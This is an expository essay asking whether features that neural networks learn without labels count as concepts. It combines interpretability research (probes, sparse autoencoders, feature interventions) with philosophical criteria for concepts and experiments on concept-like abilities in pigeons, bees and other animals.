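# Learned features that guide action without labels: are they concepts?

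## What is a learned feature, and what could make it a concept?

A learned feature is a pattern of activity inside a neural network that occurs in response to some class of inputs, such as photographs containing an airplane or sentences about one particular bridge. These patterns form during training, when a program adjusts the network's numerical settings to improve its answers, and many of them influence what the network does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, and people use them to sort things, draw inferences, remember, learn and decide. Some learned features seem to serve some of these purposes without being attached to a word. Whether they are concepts depends partly on facts about networks and partly on what one takes a concept to be.

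### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them according to its settings (the weights), applies a simple non-linear step and passes on a new list. The numbers in the list are called activations, and each position in the list corresponds to one artificial neuron, or unit. In GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the list passed between layers has 768 entries for each token (a word or piece of a word). These entries can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the activation space.

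A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions: so much of the first number, so much of the second, and so on. To measure how far the activations *h* point along a direction *φ*, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If the total is large for inputs of one class and close to zero for the rest, the direction is a feature, and the total measures how strongly it is present. A single neuron is the special case in which all the proportions but one are zero. The whole state of a layer is then roughly a sum of features, each multiplied by its strength on the input *x*:

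*h*(*x*) ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + *α*₃*φ*₃ + …

Researchers call this picture the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, describes it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The survey also cites cases where a curved surface, or several dimensions together, fits the evidence better than a single direction.

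Individual neurons often make poor features, because one neuron may respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, 768 dimensions would hold at most 768 features. Many more directions fit if they only need to be nearly at right angles. For example, a flat sheet of paper has room for two perpendicular arrows, but three arrows fit if they are 120 degrees apart. Features stored along those three arrows would interfere with each other. When one is fully on, the reading for each of the other two is off by −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. Interference is much smaller in a large space, and two directions picked at random in 768 dimensions typically interfere by about 0.04.

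Small errors still add up when many features are active together, so the scheme works only if each input activates just a few. Most online text meets that condition, according to *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025). Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons responded to several unrelated things even though features did not outnumber neurons.

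Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for a component inside the network and for the property of the input to which that component responds. This double use has caused trouble. It is safer to use two words, because one can locate the component precisely and still be wrong about what it groups together. Here, "feature" means the pattern inside the network, and "class" means the set of things that pattern groups together.

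### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one chosen property from a network's activations. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, encodes the first letter of a word. They recorded the activations for many words, labelled each word with its first letter and fitted directions that separate the letters. A probe can find only properties that a researcher has thought to look for. If it succeeds, it shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

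A sparse autoencoder learns features without the researcher choosing a property in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The encoder turns the activations into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activations and the total strength of the active features. The second penalty keeps the number of features used for each input small. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the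 variance in the activations. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so 34 million is not a count of the features in the model. Roughly 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active across a sample of ten million tokens.

An intervention tests whether a feature affects the output. The researcher removes, adds or swaps a feature while the network is running and sees what changes. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds to errors in computer code. When they set it to a high value on a correct program, the model produced an error message for a fault that did not exist. When they set it to a strongly negative value on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have had without the fault. These results are much better evidence that the feature affects the model's behaviour than any match between the feature and a set of examples.

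### Three senses of "without labels"

A class can lack any of three kinds of label. It lacks a training label if no correct answer supplied during training named it. It lacks a researcher's description if no person or automated system later attached words to the feature. It lacks a model's report if the model's own output contains no word for the class.

An image network can learn to detect an object without being trained on labels for it. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained only to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Five of these concern aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but "airplane" is not a category, and pictures of these scenes do not always contain one. Unit 150 had nevertheless become an airplane detector, presumably because airplanes help to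 tell such scenes apart. On a separate collection of photographs, a simple threshold on that unit distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6 percent balanced accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing.

The class of airplanes had no training label. Researchers described it using a program that matched the image regions that most strongly activated each unit to the closest of 1,825 visual categories. The network's output has no word for airplanes either, because the network can only return one of 365 scene names.

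The description is the least reliable of the three. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, objects that the software can only choose from its fixed list, and that one region of a picture can be described in several ways. The network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. Because most airliners are also shiny tubes, a score of 85.6 percent does not show which of the two the network is responding to.

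Other combinations are common. A feature in a newly trained sparse autoencoder has no description from researchers until someone inspects it, though the model may be able to discuss the class at length. It is also less clear what counts as a training label for a language model. Its basic training is to predict the next token of a text, so the correct answer at every position is itself a word or part of one. "Deception" is sometimes among those answers, but nobody marked which passages were deceptive, so in that sense the class of deceptive passages is as unlabelled as the airplanes.

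### Abstraction and generality

The terms "more abstract" and "higher-level" conflate two properties of features, abstraction and generality. A feature is more abstract the less its response changes when the same thing is represented in a different surface form, such as another wording, language or image style. A feature is more general the wider the class it represents, as "animal" is wider than "dog". A feature can be high on either scale and low on the other.

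| | Tied to surface form | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | the exact word "short" | the Golden Gate Bridge, in any language or in a picture |
| **General** | any word beginning with "b" | deception, in any wording |

The "short" feature that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B responds to that word, in capitals or not, and to little else. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched six models for such features, which respond to one vocabulary item and its close variants. By their strict test, GPT-2 Small has 364 of them among about 295,000 dictionary features, and 91 percent of the 364 are in the first layer, close to the raw text.

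A feature for words beginning with "b" covers a huge class of words, including "bread", "bishops" and "betrayal". But the class is based on spelling, so "bread" no longer belongs to it when translated into French as "pain". Chanin and colleagues matched one feature to each of the 26 letters. The one they studied most closely, for "s", responded to most words beginning with that letter but not to "short", for which a narrower feature responded instead. A feature learned by a sparse autoencoder can therefore miss some members of a class even when the rule for membership is simple.

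Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds almost entirely to the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker responses to similar bridges and other landmarks. When they gave the model the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, this feature was the most active each time. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the sparse autoencoder used to find it was trained only on text.

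Deception belongs in the remaining corner because lies share no vocabulary. Templeton and colleagues report several features connected with deception, but they caution that a model may have information about lies without being disposed to tell any. Most features fall somewhere between the corners. The code-error feature is fairly abstract, since it responds to a misspelt variable in three programming languages and also to division by zero, but it does not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence.

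Mixing the scales can change how a feature is classified. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives a rubric for deciding whether a surface rule or a semantic concept best explains a feature, and it lists named entities among the surface rules. That rubric could classify a feature for a single bridge as surface just because its class is narrow, no matter how many languages the feature covers.

### What kind of thing a concept is

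Interpretability researchers often require little of a "concept". Barez and colleagues define it as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is identifiable across contexts and need not have a natural human description. Unit 150 easily meets this definition, and the feature for "short" seems to as well. The definition is convenient for engineering, but it settles by stipulation whether wordless features are concepts. Philosophers have mostly required more, and they disagree about what sort of thing a concept is.

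The default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, internal symbols that combine into thoughts. If Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy, her belief has parts that stand for Dave, for Cathy and for being taller. On this view, finding a concept in a network means finding an internal state that plays such a role. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing; the system can exploit that information; doing so enables behaviour towards the thing that holds up when circumstances change a little; and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A probe gives evidence about the first condition, and interventions give evidence about the other three. Yetman leaves open whether such representations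 are concepts. On the default view they might not be, because a detector could meet all four conditions without ever combining with other states to form anything like a thought.

Other philosophers, including Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny, hold that concepts are abilities. Having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. A test for concepts would then focus more on what the network can do across many cases than on how it does it. Räz uses an undemanding version of this account that requires neither consciousness nor mental states. In his terms, a network shows that it possesses a concept's extension (the things that fall under it) through its patterns of activation. It shows that it possesses the concept's meaning by representing some of the inferential relations, for instance that a cat is an animal and usually has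 four legs.

These two accounts can imply different answers about the same machine. Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess program. It makes good sense to say that the program thinks it should get its queen out early, although nothing in it represents that thought. Someone who identifies concepts with abilities may be satisfied by reliable play, while someone who identifies them with representations will say that the relevant representation is missing. Dummett objected that inner symbols need interpreting just as much as spoken words do, so they explain nothing. The usual reply is that abilities need explaining too, and that representations are the best explanation available. Researchers can at least look inside a network and intervene on it.

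On the third account, concepts are abstract objects, the meanings of words, which the logician Gottlob Frege called senses. A sense presents a thing in a particular way. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, yet "Orwell is Blair" can be informative while "Orwell is Orwell" cannot. Christopher Peacocke uses this as a test. Two concepts differ if replacing one with the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. Researchers could check whether a network has separate features, with separate effects, for two presentations of the same thing, though they would not find the abstract objects themselves among its activations. By this standard, the airplane and the shiny tube with bars are different concepts even if they pick out exactly the same photographs, so counting correct classifications could not settle which of them the network has. Critics reply that defenders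 of the account have never explained what it is to "grasp" a sense, which leaves researchers unsure what to look for.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy resists the proposal to call representations, abilities and senses three different kinds of "concept" and treat the dispute as verbal, because each account comes with a different programme for explaining minds. It also notes that the accounts can be combined. For example, one could hold that concepts are mental representations and sort those representations by the senses they express.

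People can agree on what a concept is and still disagree on what it takes to have one. Suppose a pigeon sorts photographs by whether they show a tree. Two people who both think concepts are mental representations may disagree about whether the pigeon has the concept of a tree, because one of them requires more than sorting. The two questions are most distinct on the Fregean account, since a sense exists whether or not anyone grasps it, and Peacocke allows for concepts that no human being will ever acquire. The questions are almost the same for philosophers who equate concepts with abilities, though these philosophers still have to say which abilities count. Different philosophers have required reliable sorting, free combination with other concepts, knowledge of what follows from applying the concept, a standard by which an application can be wrong, or language. Unit 150 sorts fairly reliably,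 but it cannot meet the language requirement because its network can only return the name of a scene.

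## Does having a concept require a word for it?

The Persian philosopher Avicenna (980–1037) described a sheep that flees from the first wolf it meets. He thought the sheep judges the wolf to be hostile, although sheep have no words and, in his view, no intellect. Some modern philosophers hold that a creature without language cannot judge anything, others credit it with concepts, and still others look for a state in between.

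### Avicenna's sheep

In Avicenna's theory, to perceive something is to take in its form without its matter. *Avicenna on Abstraction* (Hasse, 2001) traces how Avicenna came to distinguish four degrees of this "abstraction". The senses take in a man's shape and colour only while he is present. Imagination keeps the image after he has gone, but it is still the image of a man of a certain size in a certain place. Estimation, a faculty that humans share with animals, picks up features that no sense organ detects, such as hostility, but only as they belong to the individual in the image. The intellect, which only humans have, removes quantity, quality, place and position, leaving the form "human being", which is equally true of every human. Abstraction in this sense removes whatever is peculiar to one individual, so it concerns generality more than staying the same across wordings or languages.

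According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Avicenna vi*, no earlier Greek, Christian or Muslim philosopher had the concept of estimation. Avicenna needed it to explain how a sheep perceives a wolf's hostility when it sees only the wolf's shape and colour. The sheep cannot be remembering the hostility, since it has never met a wolf. According to Alwishah, in *Avicenna on Animal Self-Awareness, Cognition and Identity*, Avicenna called estimation the faculty of judgment in animals and gave it the place that the intellect has in humans. Its judgments can be false. Someone who sees honey may judge it to be sweet without tasting it, but if the last yellow thing they tasted was bile, they may judge the honey to be bitter.

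Fakhr al-Dīn al-Rāzī, a later critic, thought Avicenna's theory of estimation incoherent. If the sheep perceives hostility separately from the look of the wolf, he argued, hostility is a universal and only an intellect could grasp it. If the sheep perceives hostility in the look of the wolf, the senses are enough and estimation is unnecessary. A defender of Avicenna could answer that the sheep perceives the hostility of this wolf, which is not a universal. Alwishah proposes that in estimation the sheep associates the wolf with claws, teeth and growling, imagines being attacked now, and judges that to be bad. This gives estimation a distinct function, but it is unclear where a sheep that has never met a wolf would get these associations. Al-Rāzī's dilemma also arises in modern work on animals, where researchers ask whether a pigeon has the concept of a tree or just responds to how trees look.

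### Davidson: no belief without the concept of belief

The language criterion is the view that only language users have concepts. Its best-known defence comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003). Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, declines to say which species are rational and asks instead what would make any animal rational. His answer is having propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or hoping that something is the case. Since concepts are what such thoughts consist of, a creature with no thoughts has no concepts either. The argument runs as follows:

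1. A creature has propositional attitudes only if it has beliefs.
2. It has beliefs only if it understands that a belief can be mistaken.
3. To understand this is to have the concept of belief, or at least the concept of a truth that does not depend on what anyone believes.
4. A creature can acquire that concept only by interpreting what others say.
5. So a creature without language has no beliefs, no other propositional attitudes and no concepts.

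Davidson supported the first step by arguing that attitudes come only in sets. Wanting to go indoors because it is raining involves beliefs about rain, being indoors and how one affects the other. Hardly anyone disputes this step, though people disagree about how large the set must be.

Davidson used surprise to explain the second and third steps. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. If he is surprised, in Davidson's sense, he realises that his earlier belief was false, and so he has a belief about a belief. A loud noise can startle an animal without any such thought. Surprise is therefore a sign that a creature has the concept of belief, and Davidson held that creatures without that concept have no beliefs.

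The second step is the most doubtful. Davidson wrote in 1975 that "someone cannot have a belief unless he understands the possibility of being mistaken". But being mistaken is different from understanding that one can be. A dog that digs where it buried a bone, finds nothing and tries another spot has apparently changed its mind about the bone, and it does not seem to need a thought about its own earlier state to do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davidson's reason for requiring the concept of belief as "somewhat obscure".

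Surprise does not settle whether having a concept requires a word for it. Psychologists report that infants look longer at apparently impossible events, such as an object passing through a solid wall, which is good evidence that the infants expected something else. A defender of Davidson can reply that a disappointed expectation is not surprise in his sense, because the infant has no thought about its own belief. This reply protects Davidson's premise that surprise requires the concept of belief, but it makes surprise useless as a test, because an observer would have to know whether the infant has that concept before deciding whether it is surprised.

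Davidson may not have needed to require that believers have a full concept of belief. *Davidson's Master Argument* distinguishes that requirement from a more modest one, on which a believer needs only a concept of objective truth. It also considers his later idea of triangulation, in which two creatures react to the same object and to each other, and their interaction fixes what their thoughts are about. Triangulation doesn't require either creature to have a full concept of belief. The modest requirement is easier to accept, but it makes the fourth step harder to defend, because two animals without language can react to each other and to a third thing.

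Whether a creature needs language to acquire the concept of belief is partly an empirical question. Researchers have given animals and infants many nonverbal tasks that test whether they attribute mental states to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the results as strong evidence that at least some of this ability does not depend on language. In some species of food-storing birds, for instance, individuals that have stolen from others will move their own food if another bird watched them hide it. This is evidence that they keep track of what others have seen, but weaker evidence that they understand the contrast between true and false belief, which Davidson's argument needs. The findings count against the fourth step of that argument but do not refute it.

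Davidson also argued that it is hard to say exactly what an animal thinks. If a dog knows that its master is home, and its master is Mr Smith, does the dog know that Mr Smith is home? Davidson thought that nobody has any real idea how to settle such questions. He made a similar point about a man who silently picks an apple over a pear, since repeated tests never show exactly how the man thinks of the choice. But speech can also be interpreted in several ways, so critics reply that Davidson is demanding proof, while most people who credit animals with concepts are looking for the best explanation of what the animals do.

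Food-storing birds are a good case for that approach. Some species recover more than 10,000 stores of food in a season. In controlled experiments, birds of one species took the more perishable food first. When the food they valued most became highly perishable, they switched to recovering a larger share of the longer-lasting items. This pattern is hard to explain unless the birds represent kinds of food, places and rates of decay, and use these representations together.

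The same experiments bear on the more cautious claim that only some concepts require language. *Donald Davidson*, a course page at Florida State University, connects Davidson's argument with a remark by Wittgenstein: a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it tomorrow. Avicenna similarly thought that a beaten dog fears the stick as if the blows were falling now, because animals neither anticipate the future nor recall the past as past. The food-storing birds are at least sensitive to how food changes over time, though that is much less than having a concept of tomorrow.

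### Brandom's parrot

Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, gives a different argument for the language criterion. He considers a parrot trained to say "red" whenever it sees something red, and as accurate as a person. Brandom denies that the parrot has the concept, even though it applies the word correctly, because it can't infer anything from the word. A person who calls something red knows that it is therefore coloured, that a scarlet thing is also red, and that a thing red all over is not green. Brandom compares the parrot's responses to the readings of a thermometer, which track the temperature although the thermometer draws no inferences from them.

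According to this inference criterion, having a concept means knowing what follows from applying it and what rules it out. This makes words less important than one might expect, because the parrot has the right word but doesn't know what follows from using it. Brandom then argues that inference itself requires language. In his view, making a claim means committing oneself to its consequences and accepting that others may ask for one's reasons. Only creatures that make assertions to one another can do that, so only they draw inferences in the sense required for having concepts.

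One can accept the first step without the second. Food-storing birds do more than detect things. How a bird treats a store depends on the kind of food, how fast it spoils and whether another bird was watching, whereas a thermometer does not combine its reading with other information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear what Brandom would count as an appropriate inferential process, and that animals are capable of far more than reliable detection.

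Brandom's defenders can reply that saying birds "infer" is only a manner of speaking about what happens in their brains. They can also reply that birds have representations, but of a lesser kind, because a bird cannot treat one thing as a reason for another or answer for having done so. The second reply is stronger because it can accept all the experiments, but it comes close to making language part of the meaning of "inference". A critic may then ask why a bird that can work something out must also be able to defend its conclusion, as a person can, to count as having concepts. Perhaps both have concepts, and the person can do more with them.

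### Concepts as parts that recombine

Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint (1982) sets a condition on thought that does not mention words. Anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* "for every property of being *G* of which he has a conception" (quoted in Quilty-Dunn 2020, *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*). For example, someone who can think that the sheep is white and that the wolf is hungry can also think that the sheep is hungry and that the wolf is white. The same rule applies to relations, so anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji.

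This is the strict form of the combination criterion. In a footnote, Evans limited it to properties of a suitable kind for the thing being thought about. Under that limit, someone who can think about Julius Caesar and about prime numbers need not be able to think that Caesar is a prime number. The American philosopher Elisabeth Camp rejects the limit because she holds that such thoughts are absurd but still thinkable.

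Camp also treats the criterion as a matter of degree. She describes concepts as representational abilities that are "systematically recombinable in an actively self-generated, stimulus-independent way". An animal that can recombine only some of its representations, and can use only a few of them when the thing they represent is out of sight, has conceptual thought to some extent. Creatures at the bottom of the scale, which she calls "passive reactors, at the mercy of their environments", may have rich perception, but everything they represent depends on what is in front of them. On Camp's account, a bird that remembers where it hid food and acts on that memory doesn't need a word to be some way up the scale.

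The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that a representation is a concept only if it can be used for what he calls pure predication. In the sentence "That table is brown", the word "table" helps to pick out the object, while "brown" describes it further, which is pure predication. Burge argues that perception can only pick things out, in the form "that table". His standard example of pure predication is logical inference.

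Quilty-Dunn rejects all these conditions because he thinks they confuse evidence of having a concept with having it. He imagines a thinker who has the complex concept of a horse smaller than the largest Clydesdale on Earth. Whenever this thinker tries to use the concept in a longer thought, working memory runs out and the attempt fails. The thinker cannot recombine the concept but apparently still has it, since a chip that added memory would make the combinations possible. The same limit might be normal for a whole species. He concludes that having a concept is having a certain symbol in storage, even if the creature can never retrieve it.

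The thought experiment is a good reason not to treat a failure to combine as proof that a concept is missing. It gives weaker support to the storage view, which implies that a creature might have any number of concepts that never affect what it does. Quilty-Dunn accepts that abilities can be excellent evidence for concepts, so he and Camp would often look at the same experiments and disagree only about what makes the conclusions true.

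### Mistakes and the detection of mistakes

To many philosophers, being able to sort things into classes does not seem enough for having a concept. Shea (2024) gives a human example in *Concepts*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. English speakers automatically hear a sound as either "r" or "l", with a sharp boundary between the two. They can do this without any representation of the "r" sound that they could use in deliberate thought. For Shea, it does not follow from this sorting that they have a concept of either sound.

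In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), the philosopher Colin Allen proposed three conditions under which it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of some class *X*, and not just an ability to sort *X*s. The animal systematically discriminates some *X*s from some non-*X*s, it can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and detecting them helps it to discriminate better. His reasoning is that an animal that notices its mistakes, which a thermometer cannot do, must have some grasp of *X* beyond how the thing looked when it made the mistake.

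Allen's proposal is a strong form of the error criterion, which requires a standard by which a concept's application can be wrong. The weaker form doesn't require the creature to detect its errors, since a standard can exist without anyone being aware of it. Shea recounts the case of a man who thinks he has arthritis in a muscle. He is wrong because arthritis affects only joints, whatever he believes about it. For creatures without language, some philosophers base the standard on learning and natural selection. If an alarm response persisted in a species because it helped the animals avoid predators, then responding to a harmless shadow is an error, even if no animal ever notices. Avicenna's false judgment about honey also needs only the weaker form.

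*The Uncertain Response in the Bottlenosed Dolphin* (Smith et al., 1995) reports an experiment that comes close to what Allen had in mind. A dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third response let it decline a trial and move to an easier one. The dolphin declined mostly when the tone was just below 2,100 hertz, where it was most likely to be wrong. It may have been monitoring its own uncertainty, or it may have learned that there were three classes of tone, each with its own best response. Allen's second condition also describes noticing a mistake one has already made, and declining a hard trial falls short of that.

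The philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels offer similar conditions. Parthemore's *The Genesis and Evolution of Concepts Within the Evolution of Cognition* lists them as evidence that the animal can derive new general classes from particular instances, that it behaves flexibly as a result, especially in unfamiliar situations, and that it shows surprise when it makes a mistake. Surprise here is behaviour that an observer can record. Unlike Davidson, Newen and Bartels do not treat it as proof that the animal has a concept of belief.

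Their main example is Alex, an African grey parrot that the American psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained for decades. Alex could name either the colour or the shape of the same object, depending on which she asked about. He thus treated one thing as belonging to several classes and chose among them according to the question, whereas Brandom's imaginary parrot has only a single fixed response to red things. But Alex had learned English words, so he is better evidence that an animal can have concepts than that it can have them without words.

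Parthemore notes that such conditions are guides to when we should credit an animal with concepts, which is a separate question from what a concept is. In principle, an enormous table pairing every situation with a response could imitate any behaviour. When an animal meets the conditions, that kind of explanation of its behaviour becomes implausible.

### Representing without concepts

Evans and the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke defended a middle position, that wordless creatures represent the world but do so without concepts. On this view, their representations have nonconceptual content. A state has content if it presents things as being a certain way, so that it can be accurate or inaccurate. The content is nonconceptual if a creature can be in the state without having the concepts needed to describe that content fully.

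Evans doubted that people have as many concepts of colour as there are shades they can tell apart. Someone looking at a lawn can tell apart shades of green that they have no words for and could not recognise a minute later. If this required a concept of each shade, they could not do it. John McDowell, who holds that concepts shape all human perceptual experience, replies that the person can think of "that shade" while looking at it. But a concept is usually something a person can use again, and they lose this one as soon as they look away.

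A second argument compares people with animals. A dog and its owner both see the ball land to the left of the tree, and both run there. It is natural to say that they get some of the same information from sight. If the dog lacks the concepts of a ball and a tree, then part of what the owner sees does not depend on those concepts either. According to Quilty-Dunn, evidence about perception in children and animals has moved opinion strongly toward this view.

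This position lets us say that Avicenna's sheep represents the wolf as a threat, runs as a result, and would be mistaken if the wolf were stuffed. We can add that the sheep cannot detach "threat" from the sight of the wolf and use it to think about a drought. This explains the sheep's behavior without giving it an intellect, and it shows that a representation can guide action and be open to error without being a concept.

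But the middle position depends mostly on the combination criterion, because only someone who already requires free recombination has a reason to deny that the sheep's state involves a concept. Quilty-Dunn, who does not require it, draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. He argues that perception in infants and animals tracks individual objects and assigns them to categories, and that these representations already have the structure of simple thoughts, with one part for the object and another for the category. On his view, a creature may have concepts in perception before it can reason with them.

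### Pigeons, bees and the appeal to similarity

Shea explains that researchers who study animals often use "concept" to mean that an animal's behaviour generalises across a whole category, or that the animal can learn a relation such as same and different. In the classic experiment, reported in *Complex Visual Concept in the Pigeon* (1964), Herrnstein and Loveland showed pigeons colour slides from a collection of more than 1,200, about half of which included at least one person. Pecking produced food only when the slide showed a person. The people could be near or far, partly hidden, alone or in groups. The birds came to peck much more at slides with people in them, including slides they had never seen. In 1976 Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable reported similar results for trees, bodies of water and one particular woman.

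The new slides matter because pigeons have excellent memories. Vaughan and Greene found in 1984 that pigeons could learn an arbitrary division of 320 slides and still remember it two years later. A bird that had only memorised which pictures were rewarded would do no better than chance on a picture it had never seen. Bhatt, Wasserman and colleagues measured the difference in 1988 with pigeons that chose among four keys, for cats, flowers, cars and chairs. The pigeons were right about 81 percent of the time with familiar pictures and 64 percent with new ones. Memory helped with the familiar pictures, but it could not explain why the pigeons did better on new ones than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

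Perceptual similarity might account for the rest. A new picture of a tree resembles some of the old ones in colour, texture and outline. A pigeon that pecks whenever a picture looks enough like the rewarded ones will sort trees well by appearance alone. Showing pigeons new slides does not test this explanation, because it predicts success with them too. Another common control has the same limitation. Pigeons learn groups of pictures that belong together, such as cats, more quickly than random groups, but resemblance within the group would also produce this result.

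A better control keeps the details of a picture but breaks up the object it depicts. In *The Pigeon's Analysis of Pictures* (1980), Cerella trained pigeons to respond to the cartoon character Charlie Brown, then showed them drawings of the character whose body parts had been rearranged. The birds kept responding, so they seem to have learned a collection of local features, which a person would not mistake for Charlie Brown. The result shows that a bird can sort pictures into the same groups as people do while using a different rule, though cartoons may be an unusual case and pigeons may handle photographs differently.

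Experiments on same and different try to prevent animals from relying on how particular items look, since two identical cups look nothing like two identical stars. Wasserman, Hugart and Kirkpatrick-Steger (1995) trained pigeons to peck one key when an array of 16 small pictures were all identical and another when they were all different. The birds then answered correctly about 71 percent of the time for arrays of unfamiliar pictures, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

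The birds could still have been responding to how varied an array was. Entropy measures this variety by summing −*p* log₂ *p* over the types of item in an array, where *p* is the proportion of items of each type. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different ones have 16 × (1/16 × 4) = 4 bits. Two different pictures have 1 bit, although they differ from each other as much as any two in the larger array. An animal with a concept of difference should treat the pair as different, while an animal that responds to variety should treat it as closer to "same". In 1997, Young, Wasserman and Garner reduced the number of pictures, and the pigeons increasingly answered "same" to arrays in which every picture was different. They gave intermediate responses to arrays that mixed matching and different pictures, whereas most people treat any array with a difference in it as different.

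Pigeons can do better with different training. Katz and Wright (2006) used only two pictures at a time and gradually enlarged the training set from 8 pictures to 1,024. With 8 pictures, the birds could not extend the rule to new pairs. After training with 256 or more, they were as accurate with new pairs as with familiar ones. Birds that fail at first may therefore have learned a narrow rule from a few examples, and may still be able to learn a wider one.

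*The Concepts of "Sameness" and "Difference" in an Insect* (Giurfa and colleagues, 2001) describes honeybees that transferred a matching rule from one sense to another. A bee saw a coloured disc at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and found sugar in the arm marked with the same colour. When the experimenters replaced the colours with striped patterns, the bees still chose the match very roughly 70 percent of the time. Bees that had learned the rule with smells applied it to colours. Other bees learned to choose the option that did not match, so an inborn liking for repetition cannot explain the results.

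Resemblance between the old and new items cannot explain the bees' choices either, because a smell does not look like a colour. The remaining rival explanation is a sense of familiarity. Something a bee encountered a few seconds ago may produce a weaker response in its brain than something new, and the bee could learn to follow or avoid whatever produces the weaker response. Whether the bees' ability counts as a concept of sameness depends on the criterion. The relation they sort by is very general, since it covers colours, patterns and smells. But the experiment did not test whether they could use it for anything other than choosing an arm of a maze.

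### The five criteria

The case for requiring a word depends on Davidson's claim that believers must understand error and on Brandom's claim that inference is something people do in conversation. The animal evidence does not disprove either claim, but neither philosopher gives a reason that would persuade someone who thinks food-storing birds have beliefs or make inferences. The other four criteria allow concepts without words, and they set very different standards.

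| Criterion | What a creature must do to have a concept | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | group things reliably, including new cases, in a way that guides action | many researchers who study animals, following Herrnstein |
| Combination | combine the concept freely with its others | Evans and Peacocke in a strict form; Camp by degrees; Shea for deliberate thought |
| Inference | know what follows from applying the concept and what rules it out | Brandom |
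| Error | apply it by a standard that can make an application wrong; in the strong form, detect the error | Allen, and Newen and Bartels, in strong forms |
| Language | use a language | Davidson, Brandom and Michael Dummett |

Quilty-Dunn accepts none of the five criteria, since he thinks a stored symbol is enough for having a concept. Several others combine criteria. Allen adds error detection to sorting, and Brandom requires both inference and language. The pigeons that sorted new photographs of trees meet the sorting criterion, but those experiments did not test whether the birds could combine "tree" with anything else, draw a conclusion from it or notice a mistake.

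## How does a network form classes that nobody labelled?

Herrnstein and his colleagues rewarded their pigeons for picking out the class they wanted the birds to learn. Unit 150 in the scene network picks out airplanes, though nobody trained the network to do so. During training, a program compares a network's final output with a target and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The target may be a label for some other class, the next token of a text, or a reward such as winning a game. The layers between the input and the output have no targets of their own, so they can form any features that improve the output.

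### Labels for another class

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that networks trained to recognise scenes develop detectors for objects. Their explanation is that scenes consist of objects. An airplane under a roof suggests a hangar, and an airplane on open tarmac suggests a runway. If a unit happens to respond slightly more to airplanes than to other things, strengthening that response reduces the error on several kinds of scene, so repeated updates keep strengthening it.

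The later work by Bau and colleagues supports this explanation. Units that mattered for many kinds of scene matched recognisable visual categories more closely than units that mattered for one kind or none. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When the researchers removed them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Removing the 20 most important of the layer's 512 units lowered it to 53.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy across all 365 kinds of scene hardly changed.

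A network may also form shared features because it has limited room. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, suggests that features compete for this room, and that one airplane detector would use less of it than a separate detector for each aviation scene. He adds that this is uncertain, because many successful networks have more weights than they seem to need.

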